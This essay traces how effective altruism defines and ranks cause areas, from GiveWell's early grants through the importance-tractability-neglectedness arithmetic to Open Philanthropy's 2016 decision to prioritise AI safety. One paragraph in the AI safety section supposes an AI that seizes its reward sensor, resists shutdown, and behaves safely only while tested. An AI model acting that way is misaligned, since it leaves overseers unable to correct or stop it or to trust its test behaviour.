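# Cause areas: how effective altruism divides up the world's problems

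## What a cause area is, and why GiveWell chose it as its unit

Effective altruism (EA) is partly a field of research into the best ways of helping others and partly a community of people who use that research to decide where to give money or which careers to choose. The movement rests on the claim that charities vary widely in how much they achieve. According to *What is effective altruism?*, an introduction for newcomers, some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources.

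A cause area, or cause, is a group of problems or opportunities that people treat as one item when they decide where to give or work. Examples include global health, animal welfare (which includes the effort to end factory farming) and existential risk, which covers threats of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A cause is broader than an intervention, which is a specific action meant to help, such as handing out malaria nets. Effective altruists call ranking causes against each other "cause prioritization", and they usually score a cause on its importance (how big the problem is), tractability (how far extra work would solve it) and neglectedness (how few resources it already gets). Writers still dispute the exact definition of a cause. An early and influential one came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started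 in 2007.

### Causes in the first grants, 2007–08

GiveWell says it began by looking for the best charities, switched to looking for the best projects in 2011, and by May 2013 had settled on the cause as its "fundamental unit of analysis" (*Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs*, 2013). But documents from its first year show that it was already sorting charities by cause before it had made any grants.

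*The Case for the Clear Fund*, GiveWell's business plan of April 2007, listed seven causes, three in the developing world and four in New York City, with one grant for each. GiveWell's reason for dividing charities by cause was philosophical. A malaria charity and a tuberculosis charity both aim to prevent deaths, so if one is clearly better at it, a donor can fairly prefer it. A charity that creates jobs has a different aim, and donors will disagree about how many jobs are worth a life. GiveWell did not want to hide that judgement in a conversion factor, so it proposed to rank charities within each cause and leave the choice between causes to the donor. Each cause had an ideal metric. For epidemic disease, it was the number of people alive and functioning, per dollar per year, whom disease would otherwise have killed or debilitated.

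By July the seven causes had become five, which Karnofsky announced in GiveWell's *Go time* (2007), with $25,000 for each. Two were in Africa (saving lives and economic self-support) and three were in New York (early childhood, schooling and adult employment). A total of 136 charities applied.

The scheme worked badly. GiveWell reported in *Year 1*, its review of the period, that charities within a single cause did such different things that a common metric was of limited use, and that it had chosen winners largely by intuitive argument. The rule of one grant per cause also misdirected money. Every board member had high confidence in two of the applicants for saving lives and very low confidence in all the applicants on African poverty. But the runner-up in the first group received nothing, while the best applicant in the second received a grant as large as the one given to the first group's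 winner. GiveWell blamed its "overly rigid and narrow definitions" and planned to use broader causes in the future.

GiveWell's first grants already followed causes, but GiveWell used them for almost the opposite purpose from the one they served later. In 2007 a cause marked off an area of shared values within which comparison was fair, and GiveWell declined to rank one cause above another. Five years later, its main aim was to rank them. Karnofsky's own attitude changed as well. In July 2007, in GiveWell's *My favorite cause*, he picked inner-city education and admitted that some of his reasons were not "strictly rational". One was a wish to prove wrong the people who think the poor deserve their position.

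### From charities to projects

After its first round, GiveWell learned that the best evidence was about interventions more than charities. Malaria nets had strong published research behind them, and few charities could add much from their own data. *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research* (Karnofsky, 2012) describes how GiveWell then reviewed the research on aid, listed priority programs, and looked for charities that carried them out. By 2011 it had two top charities and did not expect to find more soon. The proven interventions were few and were mostly in global health and nutrition, where large funders often worked directly with governments. Charities also seldom confined themselves to one intervention. When GiveWell asked what they would do with more money, they often listed several possibilities and asked which one GiveWell preferred.

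GiveWell responded by creating GiveWell Labs, a new arm open to any giving opportunity in any sector, whether an organisation or a single project. *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) gave it about a quarter of GiveWell's research time and at least $1 million that donors had already promised. For large and varied institutions, the project was a better unit than the charity, because a professor's research might deserve a grant even if an unrestricted gift to the whole university did not.

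This stage was short. Within eight months Karnofsky was writing about causes. In 2013 GiveWell said it had largely set aside "sector-agnostic" giving, which meant searching all fields for the most outstanding projects.

### Choosing causes "from the heart"

Karnofsky made the case for the change in May 2012, in GiveWell's *Strategic cause selection*. He thought most large foundations work in three steps. First they choose broad program areas, such as US education or the environment. Then staff talk to people in the field and write a strategy. Finally, they find grantees and keep evaluating them. He thought foundations did the second and third steps reasonably well, but did the first almost entirely "from the heart". The philanthropist or the foundation's president picked what he or she was passionate about, with no systematic review. Yet Karnofsky guessed that this choice accounts for most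 of the variation in how much good a philanthropist does.

He called this a working hypothesis. GiveWell had by then studied 100 philanthropic success stories and was going through data on what foundations fund, but neither measures how much of the difference in results comes from the cause and how much from the grantmaker's skill. The organisation that grew out of GiveWell Labs, which became Open Philanthropy in 2014 and is now Coefficient Giving, holds the view more firmly. In *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025), it calls the choice of causes the most important decision a philanthropist makes. For example, it notes that cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but attracts roughly 100 times as much research funding each year. This is good evidence that attention is out of proportion to the size of problems, but weaker evidence about how much good an extra dollar would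 do, since that also depends on how promising the research is.

Karnofsky proposed four marks of a good cause:

- There is a large gap between the world as it is and a world one can describe and aim at. In global health the gap is easy to see, because most people in rich countries already have the nutrition and cheap medical care that others lack.
- The people who would benefit cannot easily get the change by other means, such as paying for it, voting for it or relying on local charity. The very poor are often in this position, and so are the future users of basic research.
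- Few other strong philanthropists are at work on it.
- Those who are at work on it are getting excellent results, which suggests there is room for more.

Karnofsky intended the last two items on the list to favour opposite conclusions. A donor had told GiveWell that he avoided global health because the Gates Foundation was probably already finding the best opportunities there. Karnofsky thought this reasoning was partly valid, but a funder's success is also a sign that good opportunities exist. The list includes recognisable versions of the later factors of importance and neglectedness. Tractability appears only by inference from what other funders have achieved; GiveWell named it explicitly a year later.

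About a week after this post, GiveWell published its first priorities: global health and nutrition, scientific research, "meta-research" (improving the incentives and practices of research itself) and global catastrophic risks, including climate change. It left out animal welfare, explaining that its staff were "primarily interested in humanitarian giving". A reader, Colin Rust, objected in the comments that GiveWell rejected this sort of answer from donors who began with a passion for education. His objection is fair. Karnofsky's four marks can help a donor compare causes only after the donor has decided whose interests count, and at this stage GiveWell made that decision much as other foundations did.

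### The definition of 2013 and the reasons for it

In May 2013 GiveWell defined a cause, roughly, as a set of problems or opportunities that meets two conditions. The people and organisations working on them are likely to interact with each other, and evaluating many of them requires "knowledge of overlapping subjects". This definition groups problems by the expertise they require, without regard to how much good is at stake. In *Flow Through Effects Conversation*, a telephone discussion recorded in August 2013, Karnofsky described a cause as by definition "a logical thing to specialize in". Someone who knows the organisations, people and ideas in the malaria world can judge the next malaria project much more easily, but that knowledge is of little help with a project in open science.

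The first reason GiveWell gave for choosing cause areas as its unit was that a project is very hard to judge in isolation. Malaria nets are about as well proven as any intervention, yet GiveWell still had to do a great deal of work to assess the evidence and find out who else was funding them. That work then helped it assess related ideas, such as research on insecticide resistance. In unfamiliar fields, its assessments changed a lot with each new piece of information.

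GiveWell's main example was the Cochrane Collaboration, a network whose systematic reviews of medical evidence GiveWell already used and admired. In the spring of 2012 GiveWell learned that the US Cochrane Center was short of unrestricted money. *US Cochrane Center (USCC) gets our first “quick grant” recommendation* describes how staff spoke to the Wellcome Trust, the Gates and Hewlett foundations, several US government agencies and the World Health Organization to learn why, and whether other funders had found something wrong with the center. They concluded that it was short of money because major funders tended to focus on particular diseases, and support for the training and staff behind reviews fitted none of their categories. GiveWell recommended $100,000, which Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, provided. The conversations with funders also taught GiveWell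 enough about meta-research that it became the first cause GiveWell investigated in greater depth.

The case supports GiveWell's argument, since nobody could have assessed the grant without knowing the field around it. But it also shows a drawback of dividing up giving by area. Cochrane was short of money because it fell between the issue areas that large funders used. Similarly, when Good Ventures later gave the wider Collaboration $300,000 over three years, Open Philanthropy had already suspended its investigation of meta-research, and it justified the grant as "good citizenship" towards an organisation whose work GiveWell relied on.

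GiveWell's second reason was that opportunities often appear only after a funder has committed to a cause. GiveWell had expected to find finished proposals waiting for money, but Karnofsky reported in *Challenges of passive funding* (2013) that every project proposal it had seen from a large organisation had been developed for one specific funder. One professor had long wanted to propose a meta-research group but had never written the proposal because he couldn't think of a funder likely to want it. He raised the idea after reading GiveWell's post on the subject.

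GiveWell's *The importance of committing to causes* (2014) gave more examples. A Pew Charitable Trusts team working on criminal justice did not mention needing money when it first spoke with GiveWell. GiveWell learned that the team was seeking funds only after saying it was actively looking for grants to make in that field. Michael Clemens, an economist who studies migration, likewise proposed projects only after GiveWell had said it intended to fund work on labour mobility. Karnofsky's explanation was that people dislike asking for money without a clear sign of interest, and that the time spent writing a proposal is wasted if no funder wants it.

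If projects appear only after a funder commits to a cause, a funder choosing between causes can't treat a shortage of ready projects as evidence that a cause has all the money it can use. Karnofsky conceded that GiveWell would need other, perhaps rougher, ways to tell overfunded causes from underfunded ones. Robert Wiblin, who had taken part in the telephone discussion, raised the concern in a comment on the 2014 post that GiveWell would be making a high-stakes decision on little information. Karnofsky replied that the method for selecting causes would be quite different from the one GiveWell used for top charities. GiveWell's partial remedy was to begin with "shallow" investigations of about 20 hours each across many causes, and to commit for several years only to a few.

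The remaining reason was that nearly every major foundation, including some that GiveWell found impressive, already organised its giving around causes. GiveWell adopted the same unit but proposed to choose causes more carefully than foundations typically did.

It also conceded that a donor could give well without choosing causes first. The donor could fund interventions with strong formal evidence whatever their cause, as GiveWell had done for most of its history, though such interventions are rare and the search for them tends to lead back to global health and nutrition. Another option was to back outstanding people. Karnofsky thought this could work very well within a funder's own network, where deep knowledge of people replaces deep knowledge of causes, but was harder to do systematically and at scale. A third was to fund organisations and individuals so prominent that other people's opinions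 of them are easy to collect.

### Careers, and the movement's picture of itself

By the end of 2013 the unit had spread from donations to careers. In *Why pick a cause?* (2013), Benjamin Todd of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours adapted GiveWell's definition for people choosing a job. He added "core values" to the knowledge and skills that people working on a cause tend to share. People who work to end factory farming, for instance, tend to believe that animal suffering matters morally.

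Todd gave four reasons to pick a cause, at least provisionally. The main one was impact. Nobody can work out the social value of every job, but causes differ greatly and researchers had already begun to compare them, so asking whether a job supports a high-priority cause is a good first filter. A cause also gives direction without being too narrow. Someone who aims only to work at the Copenhagen Consensus Center, which ranks solutions to global problems, may be left without a goal if a better organisation displaces it, but someone who aims to work in prioritisation research can move between several employers and still use their experience. Finally, thinking about causes quickly exposes the value judgements behind a career choice, and having a goal is motivating.

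Only the first of these depends on some causes being much better than others. Almost any cause a person cared about would provide direction and motivation. The evidence was also fairly thin, since it relied on 80,000 Hours' impressions from coaching about 100 people and on GiveWell having reached a similar view. Todd said a cause matters less when someone already knows of a particular organisation worth supporting, or is so uncertain that it is better to build general skills.

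Meanwhile, the movement had begun to describe itself in the same terms. In July 2013, a week after the Effective Altruism Summit, Luke Muehlhauser published *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (2013). His areas, in rough order of size and visibility, were poverty reduction; "meta" effective altruism, meaning work to build and advise the movement; the far future, which included research on artificial intelligence; and animal suffering, for which he knew of only one organisation. He offered the list as an aid to memory and discussion, and called it "only one categorization" among many possible ones.

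Muehlhauser left out environmentalism, a possible fifth area, because he knew of few effective altruists who had examined the other four and still thought the environment most important. The groups on his list had influenced each other and had explicitly considered all four areas. That is a reasonable way to describe a community, but it makes the list depend partly on which groups were already in contact. A problem could be missing because people had considered it and judged it less important, or because nobody in those groups worked on it.

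Readers did not always keep the distinction in mind. One later commenter thought the post was good on balance but had done harm by helping to create the impression that no other focus areas existed. The commenter had often met people who spoke of "the four cause areas of EA". According to *Effective altruism as global catastrophe mitigation*, it was a standing joke in the movement by 2018 that the four areas came from a single blog post that Muehlhauser had written as a description. *The case against “EA cause areas”* raises a more serious form of the complaint, the worry that people working on a problem outside the favoured set, such as feminism, felt that their work was "not really EA" even when they used evidence and reason to find the most effective way of tackling it.

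## Drawing the boundary of a cause area

A funder choosing between causes has to decide where one ends and the next begins. GiveWell defined a cause by shared expertise, but others in the movement define it by a goal or by who stands to benefit. The choice matters because what a cause includes can change how urgent it looks.

### Expertise, goals and beneficiaries

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt's *On ‘causes’*, published by the Global Priorities Project, distinguished two senses in which people were using "cause". The first is an intervention area, a cluster of related interventions in which learning about one often helps with the others. His examples were improving health in developing countries and handing out leaflets to change behaviour, and he credited GiveWell with promoting this sense. The second is a goal, something people might devote resources to achieving as fully as they can. Some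 goals are steps towards others, as minimising existential risk may be for making the long-term future flourish.

The two senses often cover nearly the same projects, as with health work in developing countries, which is an intervention area, and maximising the years of healthy life that people there enjoy, which is a goal. But they can differ. Someone skilled at writing persuasive leaflets could promote vegetarianism or vaccination, which serve different goals, while someone whose goal is to end factory farming might give up leaflets and pay for research on meat substitutes. Where the senses differ, Cotton-Barratt preferred to keep "cause" for goals, because he thought that conversations about choosing a cause were generally about goals and that "intervention area" was a good name for the clusters. He wasn't sure, though, and asked readers which usage the community should adopt.

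He mentioned beneficiaries only in passing, as another possible basis for a definition. Some effective altruists now use them for the largest divisions: people in poor countries, animals, and future generations. In a 2021 discussion on the movement's online forum, one participant preferred this to defining causes by their goals, as Cotton-Barratt did, because a goal can be any size. "Get more academics to think about AI safety" is a goal, but it would make a very small cause. The participant admitted that dividing causes by beneficiary doesn't always work either. Research to slow ageing, for example, seems like a cause of its own, but its beneficiaries don't distinguish it from other causes.

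Michael Plant, the founder of the Happier Lives Institute, combines the approaches. In *Doing good badly*, a summary of two chapters of his doctoral thesis, he defines a "primary cause" as a problem that people want to solve for its own sake, such as poverty or pain. A "secondary cause" is a cluster of solutions that partly solves one or more of those problems, and a "meta cause", such as growing the effective altruism movement, does good only by helping other causes. Plant's primary and secondary causes are close to Cotton-Barratt's goals and intervention areas, but his scheme also includes work that benefits no particular group directly.

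The best boundary depends on the decision. A foundation hiring grantmakers can sensibly group problems by the expertise they require. Grouping by goal suits people who are willing to change their methods, and grouping by beneficiary suits those still deciding whose interests to put first. The best size for a group also depends on the decision. One commenter on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* described ever narrower groups, from international development through global health and malaria to malaria nets in a single village. A narrow group allows more precise choices, but it is a risky basis for a career plan of 10 or 20 years, because the best solution will probably have changed by then.

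### Animal welfare as a goal and as an intervention area

Cotton-Barratt drew his distinction to resolve a confusion of his own. In an earlier post he had argued that improvements in animal welfare probably have small long-term effects in themselves. People who become healthier or richer can pass on knowledge, habits and organisations to later generations, but a farm animal that suffers less passes on nothing comparable. Readers disagreed about whether this meant that animal welfare was not the best cause. Some thought it didn't, because campaigns for animals might affect the far future in other ways. Cotton-Barratt found both the argument and the rebuttals compelling.

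He resolved this by asking what a campaigner is aiming at. If the final aim is a flourishing long-term future, campaigns for animals may serve it mainly by changing what people believe and care about, since the animals' own improved lives contribute little. "Increase empathy" is therefore probably a better target than "improve animal welfare". Animal welfare is very unlikely to be the best goal for improving the far future, but it may still be a good intervention area, because some of its projects could be among the best ways to change people's values. He added that he had no equally strong reason to rule out human welfare as the best goal, though he was not claiming it was a better goal than animal welfare.

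When a reader asked what practical difference this made, Cotton-Barratt offered a tentative example. Many people may resist caring about animals because they enjoy eating meat and don't want to feel bad about it. If so, someone who wants lasting change in values might first develop good meat substitutes, then help make them normal, and only then build support for ending cruelty on farms.

Other readers were less persuaded. One objected that people can describe causes in so many ways that it isn't informative to say one goal beats another. Even if empathy were better than both animal welfare and human welfare, this reader said, animal welfare could still be a better stepping stone than human welfare. Cotton-Barratt agreed, and said he was advising people to switch from promoting animal welfare to promoting empathy. Another reader pointed out that beliefs often follow actions, so changing how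 people treat animals might be the more concrete way to change their values. Cotton-Barratt conceded that he had given no argument for promoting empathy in general over animal welfare.

So his specific advice is weakly supported, but the distinction doesn't depend on it. A donor who wants to improve the far future should choose between animal charities by their effect on people's attitudes, while one who wants less suffering now should look at their effect on animals. The two could share an intervention area and still rank its charities differently.

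### The charge of arbitrariness

The participants in the 2021 discussion were responding to a researcher who had challenged the whole idea of a cause. In 2018, the researcher had tried to classify the more than 100 cause areas on a wiki about cause prioritization. The researcher produced a diagram showing which causes contained which others, and a table of beneficiaries against forms of altruism, but finished unsure why anyone should divide the world into causes at all.

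One difficulty is deciding how broad a cause area should be. Someone who wants to compare animal welfare with work on AI could compare it with a single line of mathematical research, all technical work on AI safety, technical and policy work together, or everything that reduces existential risk. No fact about the world makes one of these choices the correct one.

The researcher also put the point more abstractly, treating a cause as a set of actions, each consisting of one person-year of work. There are endless sets to choose from. Causes can overlap, and some actions may belong to none. Someone could define a cause as the set of all the most valuable actions, which would make it the most important cause by definition. This would be of no use, because the whole task is to find out which actions those are.

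Loose boundaries can also spoil arguments. If a critic of a cause points to its worst projects and a supporter points to its best, the two may disagree about the cause even though they agree about every project. A supporter could also define the cause narrowly when critics object, so that only the strong projects count, then define it broadly later to claim the same standing for a favourite project. The researcher called this last worry theoretical and did not know whether anyone argued this way.

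Even GiveWell's boundary, which rests on shared knowledge, depends partly on who is evaluating. The researcher imagined someone who knew many fields deeply but no statistics. After learning statistics, that person could evaluate projects in all of those fields, so the expertise test would add a whole group of causes at once. This is a good reason not to treat such boundaries as facts about the world's problems. It is a weaker objection to a foundation using them, since the foundation only needs to know what its own staff can evaluate.

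The participant who favoured beneficiary groups replied that people need some initial way to divide up problems before they can search. If people were asked to list promising tasks without first thinking about causes, most would probably name whatever their society already talks about. The participant suggested spending between 10 and 1,000 hours choosing between broad causes, then moving gradually to narrower questions.

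The same participant argued that broad groups are not arbitrary, because the projects in each group depend on common premises. The value of nearly every project for animals depends on whether and how much animals can suffer, and the value of nearly every project for future generations depends on how many people the future may contain. Someone who changes their mind on one of these questions should reassess the whole group at once, because adjusting each project separately would be wasteful.

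This answer works well for the largest divisions but helps little with smaller ones. Another participant noted that alternative proteins, animal advocacy and wild animal welfare require different expertise, and that people prioritize each for different reasons. They form one cause area if causes are divided by who benefits, and perhaps three if they are divided by expertise.

Some rough evidence suggests that the choice of beneficiary matters a great deal. A commenter on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* estimated that cash given to very poor people does about 100 times as much direct good as ordinary spending in rich countries, and that malaria nets do more than 1,000 times as much. On these figures, choosing to help the very poor accounts for a factor of 100, and choosing nets over cash adds a factor of about ten. Another reader replied that interventions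 within global health can also differ about a hundredfold, so the example may understate how much the choice of intervention matters once the donor has chosen a group.

A cause area can be good even if most projects in it are not. freedomandutility (2021), in *EA cause areas are just areas where great interventions should be easier to find*, proposed treating the favoured causes as places where the search is likely to go well. On that view, belonging to a favoured cause is a reason to look at a project but doesn't prove that the project is worth funding. Excellent projects will still exist outside the favoured causes. *The case against "EA cause areas"* compares searching by cause to using a low-resolution map, on which a high but narrow peak may not appear.

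### How the boundary changes the arithmetic

Importance, tractability and neglectedness began as informal questions to ask about a cause. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Cotton-Barratt turned them into a formula in late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses this version, in which each factor is a ratio:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
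- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves good done per extra dollar. *Against neglectedness* objects that the formula therefore only restates this quantity, and that one could just as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros, the setting of *Game of Thrones*. The algebra is right, but the comparison is unfair. 80,000 Hours splits up the quantity because it is hard to estimate directly, while people can often find out how much money a problem receives or how much harm it does.

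Because of this cancellation, the answer does not depend on how widely anyone defines the problem, as long as all three ratios describe the same problem and the same use of the money.

Suppose that solving a narrow problem completely would do 5 units of good, so solving 1% of it does 0.05 units. The problem receives $10 million a year, and each 1% increase in funding solves another 0.2% of it. An extra $1 million would increase funding by 10%, which would solve 2% of the problem and do 0.1 units of good.

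If we treat this problem as part of a field that is worth 100 units and receives $1,000 million, each 1% of the field is worth 1 unit, but $1 million increases its funding by only 0.1%. If the field's average tractability is also 0.2, the estimate falls to 0.02 units, a fifth of what it was. But if the $1 million still goes to the narrow problem, it still does 0.1 units of good. That is 0.1% of the field's total value for a 0.1% increase in its funding, so the field's tractability for this use of the money is 1.0, and the estimate is 0.1 units again.

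| What the estimate describes | Good per 1% solved | % solved per 1% more money | Increase from $1m | Good from $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The narrow problem | 0.05 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.1 |
| The field, at its average tractability | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| The field, with the money going to the narrow problem | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

The wider boundary misleads only when people use the field's average instead of estimating what the money would do. This mistake is easy to make because people often know a field's size and budget but have to guess at its tractability.

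A worse error is to use different boundaries for different factors. Combining the importance of the whole field with the neglectedness of the narrow problem gives 1 × 0.2 × 10, or 2 units, which is 20 times too high. *ITN 201* (Lizka, 2025) gives a realistic example, the cause of "improving institutional decision-making". Few people work under that label, but many others already help to make institutions saner. Counting only the first group, while measuring importance by how much better the world would be if its key institutions were saner, makes the cause look far more neglected than it is. 80,000 Hours likewise warns readers to use one definition of the problem when they assess both factors.

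80,000 Hours adds that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of global health. That result is valid, but comparing malaria with a different, broadly defined cause can be misleading. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

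Widening the boundary can also raise a score, through what Lizka calls the "cause-stuffing pump". It relies on a rule of thumb that most problems differ in tractability by a factor of no more than 100. Suppose someone redefines a project to vaccinate 100 people so that it includes another 100,000 who live in a war zone and are extremely hard to reach. The importance of the problem rises about 1,000 times and its neglectedness hardly changes. If the rule of thumb limits the fall in tractability to a factor of 100, the project now seems at least ten times better, although the money will go to the same 100 people. Tractability has actually fallen about 1,000 times as well, so the good done per dollar has not changed.

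This can happen without anyone arguing in bad faith. Lizka's example is the field of preparing for an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI. A natural description of success might include the ideal use of resources beyond Earth, which would be enormously valuable but people today may have no way to influence. The example makes the 2021 worry about shifting boundaries more concrete, because an advocate may count the value of a very broad aim and then ask for money for much narrower work without noticing the change.

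*ITN 201* recommends defining a problem by the work that will count as investment in it, then reducing the estimate of its importance to match. It considers the formula most reliable for well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes. A broad definition makes sense when working on the whole field has a real advantage, such as one project helping with several parts of it. Otherwise, it is better to assess the most promising part separately.

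Real fields also contain neglected pockets like the one in the invented example. Marcus Davis, who heads the research organisation Rethink Priorities, notes in *The single-factor trap in philanthropy* that global health receives billions of dollars a year, yet GiveWell still recommends giving more to the Against Malaria Foundation. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* gives the example of nuclear war. Hundreds of millions of dollars a year go towards preventing it, but only a small fraction of that amount goes towards ways to survive the aftermath, such as research into foods that people could produce without sunlight.

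A narrow boundary can also make work look more neglected than it is. A commenter on the same essay, who worked in biotechnology, described a start-up that made sensors with an unusual kind of molecule. Almost none of its competitors used that molecule, but a great many sold tests that did the same job. The essay made a similar mistake about climate change. It said that only a few organisations worked on preserving rainforests, and another commenter replied that natural solutions of that sort were among the best-funded work in climate philanthropy.

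## How AI safety became a cause area

AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, is now one of the causes that effective altruists rate most highly. People were working on it before the movement had a name. In 2012 Karnofsky rejected the leading group's case for donations, but four years later he made the problem a major priority at Open Philanthropy. He and his colleagues published much of their reasoning, so readers can trace what changed.

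### The Singularity Institute, 2007–13

In 2007, people who later became part of effective altruism introduced Karnofsky and Hassenfeld to the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute worried about what Karnofsky calls the value alignment problem, the risk that an extremely powerful AI system would have objectives that conflict with human values.

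In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), Karnofsky recalled his first reaction. He accepted that such systems were possible in principle, could be among the most important developments in history, and were not guaranteed to be friendly. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments, and he took this as a sign that experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to state. Writing for GiveWell in 2010, he saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI but did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

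He set out his full case in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, at about the time GiveWell named global catastrophic risks as one of its first priorities. He criticised the institute's organisation and its lack of impressive endorsements or achievements. He also thought it assumed without good reason that future AI would work as an "agent", which chooses actions to reach a goal and carries them out. He thought AI might instead work as a "tool", which gives people information and leaves the decision to them. Some supporters had told him that the institute's goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would make it the best charity. Both he and the institute rejected that argument.

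Karnofsky included a reply from Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute. Muehlhauser broadly agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or mistaken but not yet clearly answered in writing. A year later, Muehlhauser listed the movement's four focus areas and included AI only as part of "the far future".

### From open question to priority, 2014–16

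Of the three factors, Karnofsky reassessed neglectedness first. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues mostly ignored the risks, or avoided the subject for fear of seeming unserious, without concrete reasons to dismiss the risks. His team began a shallow investigation of AI in January 2014.

That June, Alexander Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014) reported on a wider review of risks that could change the very long-term future. Open Philanthropy had found that most of them, apart from climate change, received little or no philanthropic attention. It guessed that people were failing to act on AI even though action might well help. Experts' silence, which had counted against the cause in 2012, now counted in its favour as a sign of neglect.

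Karnofsky's view of the problem's importance changed most after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book made arguments similar to the institute's and received much favourable attention, though Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. None of the critics Karnofsky read used his own argument about tools and agents.

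Early in 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, held a conference on AI. Many prominent researchers then called in an open letter for work to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research. In March, *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) cited the conference as a major reason GiveWell had changed its mind. GiveWell raised its estimates of the cause's importance and tractability after the letter, because experts seemed to think that the risks were real and that useful research could begin. But Musk's gift made it less certain that the field was neglected. GiveWell made biosecurity its top priority among catastrophic risks, partly because it suited a full-time specialist, and placed AI in the next group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms.

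In August, Open Philanthropy published a cause report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which covered loss of control over AI agents and the use of AI for war or social control. The field was still tiny. MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year. The Future of Life Institute had received about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total, roughly ten times Musk's gift. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the quality of the applications as very pleasing, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to fund more of them.

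The report's treatment of the open letter is less convincing. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure whether the signatories meant to endorse concern about losing control of AI. It reasoned that if they did, the problem deserved to be taken more seriously, and if they didn't, people well placed to examine the question were neglecting it, which was also a reason to invest. Since Open Philanthropy counted either reading in favour of the cause, the letter is weaker evidence of danger than it first appears.

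The decision came in May 2016. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, announced that AI would be a major priority and would get a larger commitment of senior staff time than any other focus area. He argued for it factor by factor:

- Importance had risen because he now saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. By this he meant AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
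- Neglectedness was still high. AI research was growing quickly, but little of it aimed to reduce the risks, and Musk was now concentrating on OpenAI, at that time a new non-profit laboratory.
- Tractability had risen from doubtful to "reasonable". Karnofsky had once thought that future AI would differ too much from current systems for early technical work to be relevant. The possibility of a shorter timeline weakened that objection, and researchers had shown him problems that they could start on immediately.

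One such problem concerns systems that learn by maximising a reward signal. A capable enough system might seize control of the sensor that reports its reward, set it permanently to the maximum, and resist anyone who tried to shut it down or reset the sensor. It could appear safe in testing and do this only once it had more freedom to act.

Karnofsky described the main obstacle differently in two accounts from 2016. In May he wrote that he had long considered the cause important and neglected, and that his biggest reservation was tractability. In a longer account later that year, he wrote that the most important change was that he no longer believed experts had strong unstated objections. The accounts are compatible if he always thought the problem would be important provided the argument for it was sound. But scoring a cause on importance, neglectedness and tractability doesn't separately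 assess whether the argument is sound, which seems to have mattered more than any of the three.

He also noticed that whatever had convinced him might have convinced other funders too, so the cause could stop being neglected just as he came to believe in it. He resolved to spot the next such cause sooner, and to treat a lack of expert support as weaker evidence against an idea. This approach would have helped with AI, but it makes careful investigation more important, since many ideas that experts ignore are wrong.

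The investigation had limits. Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers to talk, particularly seeking out sceptics, and spoke with 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky acknowledged a risk that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community were acting as an "echo chamber". The worry had some basis, since by 2015 Muehlhauser had left his job running MIRI and become a research analyst at GiveWell.

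Tractability remained uncertain long after the decision. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that there were few obvious ways to improve outcomes at first, so Open Philanthropy paid for academic research, new institutions and training, often for people who disagreed with each other. As late as 2020, Muehlhauser, who now directs its AI policy work, didn't know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce or increase catastrophic risks.

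### Support within the movement

Opinion in the wider movement shifted more gradually. Global health and poverty was clearly the top cause in the 2015 EA Survey, a questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism. Ratings for AI risks then rose steadily, and by 2024 the two causes were tied for first place.

About 1,850 people answered the 2024 questions about causes. They rated each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority, and could give several causes the same rating. About 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about 70% rated global health and poverty that highly. For AI, 35% chose "top priority", compared with 30% for global health.

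People who described themselves as highly engaged in the movement rated AI risks, animal welfare and building the movement itself higher than less engaged people did, and rated global health and climate change lower. The same split appeared when respondents divided the movement's resources between broad groups of causes. One of these groups was "longtermist" causes. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, when choosing what to do.

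| Group of causes | All respondents | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term, for people | about 37% | 29.6% | 45.8% |
| Longtermist, including global catastrophic risks | about 35% | 38.9% | 29.7% |

On average, respondents gave about another 24% to near-term work for animals. They disagreed widely, with some giving everything to a group that others gave nothing.

Respondents chose whether to take part, so their views may differ from those of the movement as a whole. If highly engaged people were more likely to answer, for instance, the survey overstates support for AI work. It also can't explain why more engaged people are more concerned about AI. People may come to worry about AI as they get more involved, or those who prefer other causes may drift away.

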